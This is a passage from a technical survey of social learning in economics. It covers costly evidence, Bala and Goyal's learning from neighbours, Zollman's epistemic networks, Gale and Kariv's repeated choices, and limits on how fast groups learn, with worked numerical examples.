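Sharing signals honestly would prevent these rushes, but Chari and Kehoe show that if a project pays more when fewer people invest in it, someone with a favourable signal may gain by reporting an unfavourable one.

### When private evidence has a price

Private signals have been free so far, but people often have to pay for evidence or spend time finding it. In the binary model, even a tiny fee can end learning after one person. Suppose the prior is even, a signal is right 70 percent of the time, and it costs 1 percent of the value of being right. The first person buys a signal because it raises her chance of being right from 50 to 70 percent. The second person can infer her signal from her choice. Even a contrary signal would only leave him indifferent, so he saves the fee and copies her. Everyone else does the same, and the crowd is right 70 percent of the time. With free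 signals, it would be right at least 75.3 percent of the time.

Ali builds a general theory on the principle that people buy evidence only if it could change what they do. People differ in what evidence costs them, and nobody sees what others bought. Ali calls a test affordable if, for any budget above zero, there is some chance that a person can buy the test within that budget. If no test is affordable, every test costs everyone at least some fixed minimum. Learning then fails in every kind of decision problem, because people who are nearly certain have almost nothing to gain from further evidence.

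In responsive problems, such as guessing a probability, one affordable test is enough for learning, even if it is only slightly informative. With finitely many actions, learning requires affordable tests strong enough to overturn any public confidence short of certainty.

For example, suppose that a test reveals the truth, and that its cost to each person is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the full value of being right. With an even prior, the first person buys the test half the time and otherwise guesses, so her choice is wrong with probability 1/4. The second person buys it only if it costs less than 1/4 of the value of being right. If he makes the same choice as she did, the probability that both are wrong falls to 1/5, and after *k* identical choices it is 1/(*k* + 3). After 97 identical choices, the next person buys the test with probability only 1/100, but somebody eventually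 will, and if the earlier choices were wrong, one buyer is enough to reveal it.

If the test instead costs everyone at least 5 percent of the value of being right, people stop buying it once the crowd is 95 percent sure. Mueller-Frank and Pai (2012) similarly find that when people pay to inspect the options themselves, late movers always choose the best one if and only if search costs can be arbitrarily close to zero.

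If weak signals are free but strong ones are expensive, a patient planner in Ali's model who sees all the signals keeps collecting the weak ones and learns the truth, whereas individuals stop using them once no single signal can change their choice. But even the planner stops collecting signals before becoming certain if every signal has a minimum cost and later payoffs count for less.

An agent can have an incentive both to wait and to let others pay for evidence. *Strategic investment evaluation* (Kirpalani and Madsen, 2023) studies two firms that choose both how fast to gather information and when to invest. The game has several equilibria, and the firms behave differently from each other in the one with the highest total payoff.

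When prices adjust, people stay willing to pay for weak evidence for longer. In the earlier example, a share is worth 1 or 0 and a signal is right 70 percent of the time. If we ignore the gap between the dealer's two prices, the signal brings an expected profit of 0.8 × *P* × (1 − *P*) at a price *P*, because a trader can buy or sell depending on the signal. If the signal costs 0.02, traders keep buying it until the price rises above about 0.974 or falls below about 0.026. At a fixed price of 1/2, nobody after the first person would pay for it.

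Ali proves that the market price converges to the true value if and only if some informative test is affordable. If every test has a minimum cost, the price eventually stops moving towards the truth. The gap between the dealer's buying and selling prices vanishes in both cases, because a dealer who no longer faces informed traders does not need to protect himself against them, so a narrow gap is not evidence that the price is right.

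## Seeing results as well as choices: Bala and Goyal's neighbours

Farmers can usually see both which crop a neighbour planted and how well it grew. Agents in a cascade model see only others' choices, not the private evidence behind them. Bala and Goyal's *Learning from Neighbors* (1996; final version 1998) studies agents who see both choices and results. These agents choose again in every period, and each sees her own payoffs and the choices and payoffs of certain others, her neighbours. Nobody receives private signals. All the evidence comes from using the options, so once everyone stops using one, nobody learns any more about it.

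The agents are myopic and plant whatever looks best for the coming season. They also infer nothing from a neighbour's choice of crop. If he goes back to his old crop, he has probably seen bad results on a farm they cannot see, but they count only the harvests they see themselves. Bala and Goyal call such agents "bounded Bayesian". A fully rational farmer would have to guess what each neighbour had seen, and also weigh the value of experimenting and the temptation to leave it to others.

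The rule for updating is Bayes' rule applied to all the results in view. Let μ(θ) be the probability that a farmer gives to state θ at the start of a season. For each neighbour j, let c be the crop that j planted, z the result, and φ(z; c, θ) the probability of that result from that crop in state θ. Each farmer counts as her own neighbour. Her probability for the next season is

μ′(θ) = μ(θ) × ∏ φ(z; c, θ) ÷ Σ [ μ(θ′) × ∏ φ(z; c, θ′) ]

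where the products run over her neighbours and the sum runs over all possible states θ′.

Suppose everyone knows that an old crop succeeds half the time, but not whether a new one succeeds 60 or 40 percent of the time. Each success with the new crop multiplies by 1.5 the odds that it is the better one, each failure divides them by 1.5, and results from the old crop don't change them. A farmer who starts out 55 percent sure of the new crop, and sees one success and two failures with it, is then only 45 percent sure and goes back to the old one.

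A farmer with no neighbours and the same prior permanently gives up the new crop as soon as her failures outnumber her successes. Even if the new crop is better, this happens with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

### Why everyone ends up with the same payoff

Bala and Goyal call a society connected if a chain of people, each watching the next, leads from any member to any other. They prove that in a connected society everyone has the same expected payoff in the long run.

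The proof starts with one farmer, Ann. From her own point of view, her beliefs are a martingale, like the public belief in a herding model, so they converge. If she plants a crop forever, she sees an endless series of results from it and learns its true success rate, so the payoff she expects matches the payoff she gets. If she keeps planting two crops forever, she learns both rates, and they must be equal, or she would have dropped the worse one.

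Suppose next that Ann watches Ben. She sees endless results from whatever crop Ben settles on, so she learns its success rate too. If it did better than her own crop, she would switch. Ann's long-run payoff is therefore at least as high as Ben's. If Ben watches Cara, his payoff is at least as high as Cara's, and so is Ann's. In a connected society, a chain also leads from Cara back to Ann, so Cara's payoff is at least as high as Ann's, and all three payoffs are equal.

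A society therefore cannot split permanently between a better crop and a worse one. It can still settle on the worse one, because the theorem's conclusion also holds when everybody plants the old crop. This has some chance of happening in any finite society, since everyone may begin with a long enough run of failures.

### Five farmers whom everyone watches

Bala and Goyal show that even an infinite society, where some members are bound to have good luck, can settle on the worse choice. In their example, infinitely many farmers are arranged along a line. Each watches the farmers on either side, and everyone also watches the same five farmers, whom Bala and Goyal call the Royal Family. The five might represent large farms or research stations or, if the agents are shoppers, the testers at a consumer magazine.

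Suppose the new crop succeeds 60 percent of the time, and everyone's prior that it is better lies strictly between 1/2 and 9/13 (about 69 percent), so the odds in its favour start strictly between 1 and 2.25. Everyone plants it in the first season. The probability that it fails for all five members of the Royal Family is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent.

Every other farmer sees these five failures and at most three successes, one from her own field and two from the fields next to it. She therefore sees at least two more failures than successes, which divides her odds by at least 1.5², or 2.25, and takes them below 1. Everybody goes back to the old crop in the second season, so no further evidence about the new one ever appears.

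Meanwhile 60 percent of the infinitely many farmers have just had a success. Results from the first thousand fields would on average put the odds on the new crop at about 10³⁵ to 1, but no farmer sees more than eight fields. Farmers who also drew inferences from their neighbours' choices would do no better, because everyone gives up the new crop whatever happened in her own field. Her neighbours therefore learn nothing from seeing her give it up, just as in an information cascade.

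Without the Royal Family, the same society is certain to learn that the new crop is better. The extra links make the whole society worse off, even though each one gives a farmer more evidence.

### Independent neighbourhoods

Bala and Goyal explain the difference by what they call local independence. Two people are locally independent if nobody belongs to both their neighbourhoods. On the line without the Royal Family, farmers 0, 3, 6, 9 and so on are locally independent, because each sees three fields and no two of them see the same field.

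A field in which the new crop succeeds 60 percent of the time has a one-in-three chance of never showing more failures than successes. The probability that all three fields in any one farmer's neighbourhood do this is 1/27. When they do, the farmer's odds never fall below where they started, and she plants the new crop forever. If even one farmer does so, everyone else eventually adopts the new crop too, by the equal-payoff theorem.

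With m independent neighbourhoods, the chance that none of them contains such a farmer is

(1 − 1/27)^m

so the society fails with at most this probability. The general bound has the same form, with some other positive number in place of 1/27. A circle of 300 farmers has 100 independent neighbourhoods, which puts the chance of failure below 2.3 percent. For 3,000 farmers it is below one in ten million billion. The true chance can be a good deal lower, because a farmer may keep planting the new crop after a worse start than the proof allows for. When Bala and Goyal simulated circles of different sizes, the logarithm of the failure rate fell almost exactly in a straight line as the circle grew, which is what the bound predicts.

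The neighbourhoods are not independent because every one of them includes the five members of the Royal Family. If only the farmers on one half of the line watch the family, the society still learns, since the other half contains infinitely many independent neighbourhoods. In simulations of societies of 100 people with a Royal Family of one to ten members, the failure rate was as high as 20 percent.

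A society with a Royal Family can still learn if its members' prior beliefs vary enough. If, for every level of confidence short of certainty, some farmer starts out at least that confident in the new crop, then someone will keep planting it through the family's bad luck. Bala and Goyal admit that learning then depends almost entirely on one very optimistic person.

The other way out resembles unbounded private signals. If yields have normally distributed errors, a single good enough harvest can outweigh any amount of bad news from the family, and among infinitely many independent farmers someone will have one. By contrast, a harvest that can only succeed or fail never multiplies the odds by more than 1.5.

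### Simulated farmers

Bala and Goyal also simulated how a new crop spreads among 400 farmers on a 20 by 20 grid, where each farmer watches her eight neighbours. The old crop succeeded 50 percent of the time and the new one 55 percent, but at the start only about one farmer in a hundred thought the new one was better.

In one run three farmers began with the new crop, and by period 25 one of them had given it up after bad results. Clusters of adopters grew around the other two and had almost met by period 50, when they covered 15 percent of the farms. They covered 41 percent by period 100 and nearly all by period 200. The share of adopters followed an S-shaped logistic curve (R² of 0.987) about as closely as the real spread of hybrid corn did in a well-known study by Zvi Griliches. When the new crop succeeded 57 percent of the time, it spread about twice as fast.

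The simulated curves start slowly, as the spread of hybrid corn did, but without the cascade that Bikhchandani and colleagues saw in the corn's spread. Many other processes, such as epidemics, also produce S-shaped curves, so the good fit is weak evidence for this model in particular. Learning from neighbours also makes the curve's departures from a perfect logistic persist from one period to the next, and Bala and Goyal point to this as a sharper test that researchers could apply to real data.

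If two crops are equally good, different groups can keep growing different ones forever. Bala and Goyal study two groups that start with different crops. Everyone watches her whole group, and some members of each group also watch members of the other. Suppose both crops succeed 60 percent of the time and each group has ten members. If only one member of each group watches someone in the other, there is a positive chance that the groups never settle on the same crop, because that member sees ten fields of her own group's crop and only one of the other. If all twenty watch one another, they always end up with the same crop.

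### When everyone sees every result

Once people can see everyone's results, it matters little whether they act once or many times. Suppose people arrive one at a time, see all the earlier choices and results, and choose once between the old and new crops. If all of them start out 55 percent sure that the new crop is better, they abandon it as soon as failures outnumber successes. An endless line of such people therefore fails with probability two thirds, the same as the farmer with no neighbours.

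Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that this kind of failure is general. In their model, based on online reviews, customers choose between two products with unknown payoffs, starting with a few reviews of each. They may judge a product by its average review or by any other figure within a confidence interval around that average. If the interval does not widen as the number of customers grows, there is a fixed positive chance that all but a few customers choose the worse product.

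A small share of optimists does much to prevent this, because they keep trying a product whose quality is still uncertain. In the crop example, suppose one arrival in a hundred starts out 98.5 percent sure that the new crop is better. Such a person gives up only when failures lead successes by eleven, and the chance that this ever happens is (2/3)¹¹, or 1.2 percent. The optimists' results eventually persuade everyone else to return to the new crop.

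People who choose more than once and look ahead can also have a selfish reason to experiment. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) considers agents who make a few decisions each. Even an agent with only two decisions may try the less familiar option first in case it proves worth repeating, and many such trials can add up to enough evidence for the whole population.

### Scientists who share less

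Philosophers of science took up the model because scientists also choose which method to work on, and learn about a method only when somebody tries it. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives an example with four medical researchers. The probabilities they give to a new treatment being better than the standard one are 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent, so only the last two try it. The new treatment is actually better, but each of the two has a 40 percent chance of a result that counts mildly against it. Both get such a result 16 percent of the time. If all four researchers then see both results, even the most hopeful one drops to 46 percent and nobody tries the treatment again. If she had seen only her own result, she would still have been about 56 percent sure and would have run another trial.

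Zollman then simulated communities of up to ten researchers, each of whom treated 1,000 patients per round. The standard treatment worked 50 percent of the time. The new one worked 50.1 percent of the time, but the researchers knew only that its success rate was either 50.1 or 49.9 percent, and they began with random beliefs about which it was. A run ended when all the researchers had gone back to the standard treatment, or when all were more than 99.99 percent sure that the new one was better.

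Zollman compared three networks of researchers. In a cycle, each researcher sees the results of two others. A wheel adds one researcher at the centre whom everyone sees, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. In 10,000 runs for each case, the cycle found the better treatment most often at every network size and the complete network least often. The complete network was much faster when it succeeded.

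Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six researchers. The best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist. Sparser networks did better. Among networks of six, success rates ran from roughly 80 to 90 percent, and the most reliable networks took several times as long as the fastest. It made no difference how unequally the links were spread. In small groups, the harm seems to come from the number of links rather than from having a Royal Family.

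This happens because unlucky results reach more people when a network has more links. When the new treatment did worse than expected, about four times as many people switched away from it in a highly connected network as in a sparse one. In a sparse network, some disagreement lasts longer, so somebody keeps working on the new treatment. If the standard treatment is better, people in every network eventually learn this, because they keep trying the new one until they are convinced that it is worse.

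Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of parameter values. They found that the cycle's advantage over the complete network, which they call the "Zollman effect", appears only when the problem is hard. Zollman's problem is very hard because a researcher learns almost nothing from a single round. A treatment that works 50.1 percent of the time cures fewer than half of 1,000 patients in 46 percent of trials.

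With ten researchers and 1,000 patients each, the advantage shrinks to less than two percentage points if the new treatment works 51 percent of the time, and disappears at 52.5 percent. It also shrinks when researchers treat more patients per round. Zollman had written that the order of the three networks stays the same however much the treatments differ. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the order reverse, but over most of the range they tried, they detected no difference between the networks.

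The effect is also weaker in larger communities. With 100 researchers and Zollman's own success rates, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12 percent of runs and the cycle found it in every run. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, and the cycle took 1,977. A Royal Family can mislead an infinite society because everyone relies on the same five fields and sees few others. Everyone in a complete network of 100 researchers also relies on the same results, but about fifty people produce them.

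Rosenstock and colleagues also find it odd to respond to a shortage of good data by passing on less of it. If researchers are stubborn, or sometimes try the method they think is worse, both methods continue to be tested while everyone still sees all the results. Requiring more data for a conclusion would help in the same way. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman found in 2016 that the complete network can do better than the cycle when researchers experiment at random.

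*Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares five ways of avoiding a hasty consensus, including larger communities and stronger prior beliefs. Cutting links is only one of the ways that work, and gains in accuracy often require a lot of resources. The case for sparse communication is therefore strongest when a small group has little data and two nearly equal options, which is also when a wrong choice does the least harm per patient.

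Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) find a related effect in *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*. They simulate cooperative agents who process information perfectly, and find that unrestricted exchange can still make the group's beliefs less accurate. They recommend considering limits on the flow of information when designing social media platforms. A simulation of ideal agents seems weak support for that recommendation until somebody tests its results as widely as Rosenstock and colleagues tested Zollman's.

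### Results without choices

People sometimes see others' outcomes but not their choices. A parent may know which children in a class fell ill but not which ones had been vaccinated. Danenberg and Wolitzky study this case in a queue with two states and two actions. Each person acts once, after receiving a private signal and seeing whether each earlier person's outcome was good or bad. The crowd can get stuck because people cannot tell whether a result came from the state or from the action. Abandoning an informative option cannot be the cause, since every action gives some evidence about the state.

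In one of their examples, each of two planting techniques suits one of two types of soil. A crop succeeds with probability 3/4 if the technique suits the soil and 1/4 if it does not. All the farmers have the same soil, but nobody knows its type. If the two types are equally likely and private signals are those of the uniform case, each farmer picks the right technique 75 percent of the time whichever type the soil is, so her crop succeeds 62.5 percent of the time on either type. Neither her neighbours nor anyone later in the queue learns anything about the soil from whether her crop succeeds.

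Danenberg and Wolitzky call such a public belief a confounding point. It resembles the confounded learning that opposed tastes can cause, but here everyone wants the same thing. A confounding point always exists when, as in this example, each action makes a good outcome more likely in the state it suits.

A prior of exactly one half would be rare, so the confounding point matters if the public belief moves towards it from elsewhere. With the uniform signals, it does. Near one half, a success moves the log odds about 40 percent further from zero, and a failure moves them two thirds of the way back. Failures are less common but have the larger effect, so on balance the belief moves towards one half.

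If the prior for one soil type is 60 percent, the belief can never cross one half, and the averaging argument used for opposed tastes gives an 80 percent chance that it ends at one half. The farmers then keep choosing the wrong technique a quarter of the time. With the same signals, they would be certain to learn the truth if choices were visible.

Less accurate private signals would keep the farmers from getting stuck. Suppose that private beliefs lie only between 37.5 and 62.5 percent, and that the prior for the first soil type is 65 percent. No signal can then change the first farmer's choice, so everyone knows which technique she used. A success triples the odds that the soil is of the first type, and a failure divides them by three. The confounding point at one half still exists, but the belief now moves away from it. In this example, farmers can get stuck if private beliefs range more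 widely than about 30 to 70 percent. With a narrower range, they learn the soil type unless the prior is one half or one of the rare values from which the belief can land exactly on one half.

In the vaccination example, by contrast, the action and the state push the outcome in opposite directions. Suppose an unvaccinated child has a 90 percent chance of falling ill if a disease is highly infectious and an 80 percent chance if it is not, and vaccination cuts these chances to 20 and 10 percent. Parents want to vaccinate only if the disease is highly infectious.

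If 50 percent of parents would vaccinate against the milder disease and 64 percent against the worse one, 45 percent of children fall ill either way, so nobody can tell from the illness rate which disease it is. Such a gap in vaccination can arise only if parents have fairly good private information, which in this example means private beliefs that range at least from 36 to 64 percent. If the range is narrower, the crowd learns which disease it is from any prior. If it is wider, there are two confounding points, and the crowd's belief can settle at either.

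The result depends on there being only two possible outcomes. If people can see three or more, such as how ill each child was, the result requires every outcome to be equally likely in both states at the same public belief, which almost never happens. The way people learn from one another also matters. In a 2018 model by Wolitzky, a very large population acts in each period and newcomers see a random sample of outcomes. With a vaccine-like technology, accurate private signals help the population learn, while weak ones prevent it from learning.

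## Neighbours who choose again and again

Bala and Goyal's farmers learn from their neighbours' harvests but infer nothing from which crops the neighbours plant. In 2003 Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv studied people who see only their neighbours' choices and infer everything from them that Bayes' rule allows. Each member of a network receives one private signal at the start. In every round, all members choose myopically and at the same time, then see what their neighbours chose.

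An example with two people shows how the inferences work. Ruth and Sam each receive a random number between −1 and 1. The right action is "plus" if the two numbers add up to more than zero and "minus" otherwise. Ruth's number is −0.6 and Sam's is 0.55, so minus is right. In each round, each person adds their own number to the average of the values the other's number could still have, and chooses the action that matches the sign of the total.

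| Round | Sam's number, as far as Ruth knows | Ruth's expected total | Ruth chooses | Ruth's number, as far as Sam knows | Sam's expected total | Sam chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | −0.6 | minus | −1 to 1 | 0.55 | plus |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.1 | minus | −1 to 0 | 0.05 | plus |
| 3 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.15 | plus | −1 to −0.5 | −0.2 | minus |
| 4 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.025 | plus | −0.75 to −0.5 | −0.075 | minus |
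| 5 | 0.5 to 0.625 | −0.0375 | minus | −0.625 to −0.5 | −0.0125 | minus |

When Sam chooses plus in round 1, Ruth learns that his number is positive. She expects it to be 0.5, which does not outweigh her −0.6, so she stays with minus. Sam expects her number to be −0.5, which does not outweigh his own, so he stays with plus. Ruth now knows that his number is above 0.5, since he would otherwise have switched, and she expects it to be 0.75. That outweighs her −0.6, so she switches to plus. Sam now expects her number to be −0.75 and switches to minus.

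Sam would have stayed with plus if his number were above 0.75, so after the swap Ruth lowers her estimate of it to 0.625, which is still enough to keep her on plus in round 4. Sam stays with minus in that round, so his number must be below 0.625. Ruth's estimate falls to 0.5625, and she goes back to minus in round 5. Sam now estimates her number at −0.5625, which still outweighs his 0.55, so he stays with minus and they agree. After seeing each other's choices in round 5, both are certain that minus is right.

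In each round, the two agents in effect compare the sizes of their numbers with the midpoint of a range that then halves, and they agree once the midpoint falls between the two sizes. Half of pairs agree in round 1 and half of the remaining pairs agree in each later round, so one pair in sixteen still disagrees after four rounds. Unless the numbers cancel exactly, the agents always end up choosing the right action.

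### Why lasting disagreement needs a tie

*Opinion Exchange Dynamics* states Gale and Kariv's general result for any network that is connected in Bala and Goyal's sense. If two neighbours settle on different actions, each must be indifferent between the two actions.

Suppose that Ruth watches Sam and never forgets anything. Her expected payoff cannot fall from one round to the next, and she can always do as well as he did by copying his last choice. As in Bala and Goyal's theorem, everyone's long-run payoff is therefore the same. It follows that Ruth and Sam can settle on different actions only if she thinks the two are equally good. If she sometimes thought hers strictly better, her average payoff would be higher than his, because she knows his choice as well as her own evidence, and this would contradict the equality. The argument holds even if signals are correlated or there are more than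 two states. In 2009 Dinah Rosenberg, Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille corrected an error in the original proof and extended the result to forward-looking people.

Ties do happen when signals are coarse. If Ruth has a signal for restaurant A and Sam has an equally accurate one for B, both see even odds after the first round. If each then follows their own signal, they can keep choosing different restaurants forever.

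An older result about conversation is a special case. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities are common knowledge. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that if two such people repeatedly tell each other their probabilities and revise them, the probabilities match after finitely many exchanges. In Lee's problem, choosing a number amounts to announcing one's probability. Each belief has only one best choice, so ties cannot occur and neighbours must end up with the same belief. If there are finitely many possible signal combinations, M, a group of n people stops changing its choices after at most n × M rounds. For ten people with two possible signals each, the limit is 10,240 rounds.

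### Agreement without pooling

If signals are independent given the state and everyone ends up with the same belief, it is the belief they would have reached by sharing all their signals. If they agree only on an action, that action may reflect much less of the information in their signals.

Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tom choose repeatedly between restaurants A and B, each equally likely to be the better one. Each person has a signal that is equally likely to be 60 or 80 percent accurate, and only its owner knows which. Ruth's and Sam's signals favour A and are 60 percent accurate, while Tom's favours B and is 80 percent accurate. In the first round everyone follows their own signal. To an observer, each choice is as informative as a signal that is 70 percent accurate.

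Tom sees two choices of A, whose odds of 5.4 to 1 outweigh his own odds of 4 to 1 for B, so he switches to A. Ruth sees one choice of each restaurant, which cancel out, so she stays with A, as does Sam. All three would have made the same choices with signals of either accuracy, so the second round gives them no new information. They choose A from then on, even though their three signals together favour B by 1.8 to 1.

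Tom can break the deadlock if he cares about later rounds. Suppose the other two are myopic and he stays with B in the second round. He would have no reason to do this if his signal were 60 percent accurate, since A would then be the better choice however accurate the other signals were. Ruth and Sam therefore conclude that his signal is 80 percent accurate. In the third round, each of them switches to B if their own signal is 60 percent accurate and stays with A if it is 80 percent accurate, so Tom learns how accurate both signals are.

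Staying with B lowers Tom's chance of being right in the second round by 15 percentage points, but what he learns raises that chance from 57.6 to 65.9 percent in every round from the fourth onwards. Staying with B is worthwhile if he values each round more than 72 percent as much as the one before.

### Large groups

In many large networks, myopic people are very likely to settle on the right action even though their agreement leaves out some of their information. Elchanan Mossel, Allan Sly and Omer Tamuz proved that if watching is always mutual, and private beliefs vary continuously so that ties do not occur, the probability that everyone settles on the right action tends to one as a connected network grows. This holds for networks of any shape, and even for bounded signals, which can lead a queue to herd on the wrong action.

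One step of the proof shows where the extra information comes from. A person's choice in round t depends only on the signals of people within t steps of her, so people far apart make nearly independent choices, given the state. If three such choices are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. So if a large network agreed on an action with only an 80 percent chance of being right, somebody in it could do better by combining choices from distant places.

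When watching isn't mutual, adding more people may not reduce errors. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* gives the example of a "Senate" of 100 people who pool their signals perfectly, while everyone else sees only the Senate's decision. If each signal is right two times in three, the decision outweighs any one person's signal, so everyone follows it. The Senate is wrong about three times in 10,000, however many people follow it. A Senate of five would be wrong 21 percent of the time, and everyone would still follow it.

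Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2012), in *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks*, find that forward-looking people also generally reach a consensus. But the consensus is guaranteed to be right only if there is a limit on how many neighbours anyone observes. Without the limit, there are networks in which myopic people learn and forward-looking people do not. Arieli and Mueller-Frank showed that the limit is unnecessary when actions reveal beliefs.

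These results all follow people round by round, whereas *Social Learning Equilibria* (Mossel, Mueller-Frank and colleagues, 2012) describes only the end state. In a social learning equilibrium, each person has her own signal and some information about other people's signals, however she obtained it, and takes the best action given both. Long-run behaviour in any equilibrium of a wide class of games fits this description. The class includes queues and networks of people who choose repeatedly. It also includes, for example, a queue in which people arrive in groups, talk to whoever is next to them and may change their minds for five rounds.

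In an infinitely large group with two states, two actions and independent signals, people who know everybody's final action all take the same one. That action is right at least as often as one based on the strongest possible private signal. If private beliefs range from 25 to 75 percent, the group is right at least 75 percent of the time, which is exactly what the bounded queue achieved.

To see why, suppose the agreed action were right only 70 percent of the time. In a group that large, almost nobody's signal noticeably affects what the group does, so for most people the group's action and their own signal are nearly independent evidence. Someone with a signal close to 75 percent against the group would follow the signal, breaking the agreement. The argument also holds if people near one another share sources, provided that each person's signal is almost independent of all but a limited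 number of others.

A social learning equilibrium does not specify how long a group takes to settle. There may also be several equilibria, one of which always pools all the information, so the 75 percent figure is only a lower bound.

### Fresh signals in every period

Many people keep receiving new evidence. For example, shopkeepers in different towns who sell the same new product learn about demand from their own customers every week and can also see one another's prices. Someone who gets a new signal every period eventually learns the truth even without seeing anyone else, whether signals are bounded or unbounded, so what matters is how fast they learn. The chance of a mistake eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per period, unlike in a queue, where each person has only one signal.

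If signals are right 75 percent of the time, a person alone needs about 16 periods for each tenfold cut in the chance of a mistake. A group of 100 who shared all their signals would learn 100 times as fast, making about six such cuts per period. Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014), in *Rational Groupthink*, show that myopic people who see only one another's actions learn far more slowly than this. When signals have normal errors, a group of any size eventually makes mistakes more often than four people who share their signals.

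Suppose that 10,000 people each get a reading in every period that equals 1 in one state and −1 in the other, plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 100. In the first period they follow their own readings, which are right 50.4 percent of the time. A majority of 100 votes then has odds of about 5 to 1 of being right. A typical reading changes the odds by only about 2 percent, so in the second period almost everyone joins the majority, and they usually stay with it for many periods. The first-period majority is right about 79 percent of the time. If people shared their readings, they would be right 99.9 percent of the time by the tenth period.

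A wrong majority eventually breaks up because private evidence keeps accumulating. But each person needs strong evidence to dissent, and takes the others' agreement as a sign that they lack such evidence. Harel and colleagues prove that when a wrong consensus lasts long enough, every member's own signals almost certainly point strongly to the right action, yet nobody acts on them.

Huang and colleagues extend the speed limit to forward-looking people and to any connected network. A forward-looking person may choose a worse action for a while, as Tom did, but she can always copy a neighbour. If she values each period 90 percent as much as the one before, her expected loss is never more than ten times her neighbour's loss in the previous period. A fixed multiple does not affect the long-run rate, so everyone learns at the same speed. Once a person is nearly certain, she would lose more by choosing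 the wrong action than she could gain by learning from it, so after some finite time everybody behaves myopically.

The speed of learning is limited because each person's private evidence can grow in each period by at most the strength of the strongest possible signal. If people learned much faster than that, their neighbours' actions would soon be far stronger evidence than all their own signals. They would then ignore their signals, and their actions would reveal nothing new, so learning could not continue at that speed. When signals are right 90 percent of the time, 1,000 people never learn faster than ten people who share their signals with each other, so at least 99 percent of the information is lost.

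A planner who dictated everyone's behaviour could not escape the limit either. Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, proves that under any strategies whatever, somebody in the group learns no faster than a bound that does not depend on the group's size. If signals are right with probability p, the bound is

(2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p))

which is 0.549 at p = 0.75, compared with 0.144 for a person alone. The slowest learner therefore needs at least four periods for each tenfold cut in the chance of a mistake, even in a group of a million.

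Brandl considers a group in which everyone is choosing A. For mistakes to become rare very quickly, people must almost never abandon A when A is right. But each signal is only somewhat more likely when A is wrong than when it is right, so a sequence of signals that would make someone abandon A is also rare when A is wrong. If mistakes vanish faster than the bound allows, there is a positive chance that nobody ever leaves a wrong consensus on A.

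Some people can learn faster if others keep making mistakes. If half the group always follow their latest signal, they are wrong a quarter of the time forever, but the other half can infer all those signals and learn at a rate that grows with the size of the group. This is not an equilibrium, because anyone in the first half would do better by copying the other half. The bound also disappears if each state has two equally good actions, because people can then reveal their signals by which of the two they choose, without making a mistake.

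With many people and independent signals, a planner can come as close to the bound as she likes. She has everyone follow their own signals when these are decisive and otherwise join the previous period's majority. Without a planner, the scheme would fail because people who cared only about their own payoffs would do better by always following the majority. Brandl could not establish how much faster people learn in equilibrium than a person does alone.

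When the state keeps changing, differences in the quality of people's signals become useful. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2018), in *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State*, give the example of newspapers that know a quantity's value last period and have their own readings of its current value. Suppose the value has risen from 10 to 14, and newspapers of equal quality give the old value and their reading equal weight. They report 12 on average, and someone who reads any number of them a period later cannot separate the new information from the old. Suppose other newspapers have worse readings, give them a weight of a quarter, and so report 11 on average. A reader of both groups who knows the weights can compute 3 × 12 − 2 × 11 = 14. Dasaratha and colleagues find that pooling information works well in many large random networks if everyone has many neighbours of at least two different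 signal qualities, and that it is inefficient in every network if all signals are of the same quality.

### How hard the inference is

Ruth and Sam's calculation was short because each saw everything the other saw. In a larger network, Ruth must work out what each neighbour has seen of people she cannot see. Her own choices may also influence, through a chain of others, the choices she sees later, and she must avoid counting that influence as new evidence. Gale and Kariv called the difficulty of solving their model "massive even in the case of three persons".

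Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues prove in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (2017) that finding the best myopic action can be NP-hard as early as the third round, when each person has one signal. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also give efficient methods for thousands of other problems, and most computer scientists believe no such methods exist.

The proof uses a network like this. Suppose 1,000 villagers have signals and each go-between watches two of them. A go-between adopts in the second round if at least one of her two villagers adopted in the first. Ruth sees only the go-betweens, and all of them adopt. She can infer that every watched pair includes a villager with a favourable signal, but the strength of this evidence depends on how few favourable signals could account for it. If 850 would be enough, the evidence is much weaker than if it takes 999. Telling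 these two cases apart is NP-hard in general. Hazła and colleagues add one more person whose contrary evidence lies between the two strengths, so Ruth should be almost certain of one state if 850 are enough and of the other if it takes 999. Even a rough approximation of her belief is therefore hard to compute, and the same is true when people announce their exact beliefs, as in Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's dialogue.

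This is a worst-case result. It depends on specially built networks and very unlikely signals, so it does not show that the computation is hard in ordinary networks. But the general method that Hazła and colleagues describe keeps track of every possible combination of signals, and when each signal has two possible values, each extra person roughly quadruples the work. That is a lot to ask of people in ordinary networks, or of the subjects whom Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2022) asked to guess repeatedly in this kind of setting.

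The calculations are much easier in some networks. If Ruth can see everyone whose choices affect the people she watches, she can consider each person's signal separately, as in a queue with a visible history. A long line in which everyone watches the person on each side is also manageable, even though by the tenth period 100 signals may have influenced a person's choice, which allows about 10³⁰ combinations. Huang and colleagues can avoid listing these combinations because, given the state and a person's own choices, the choices of her left and right neighbours are independent. They find that in each of the first ten periods, myopic people on the line are right less often than five people who share their signals, however long the line is.

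## What people do in experiments, and models of mistaken inference

Most of the results so far assume that people draw correct conclusions from everything they see. Laboratory experiments can test that assumption, because the experimenter hands out the signals and can work out what each person should do.

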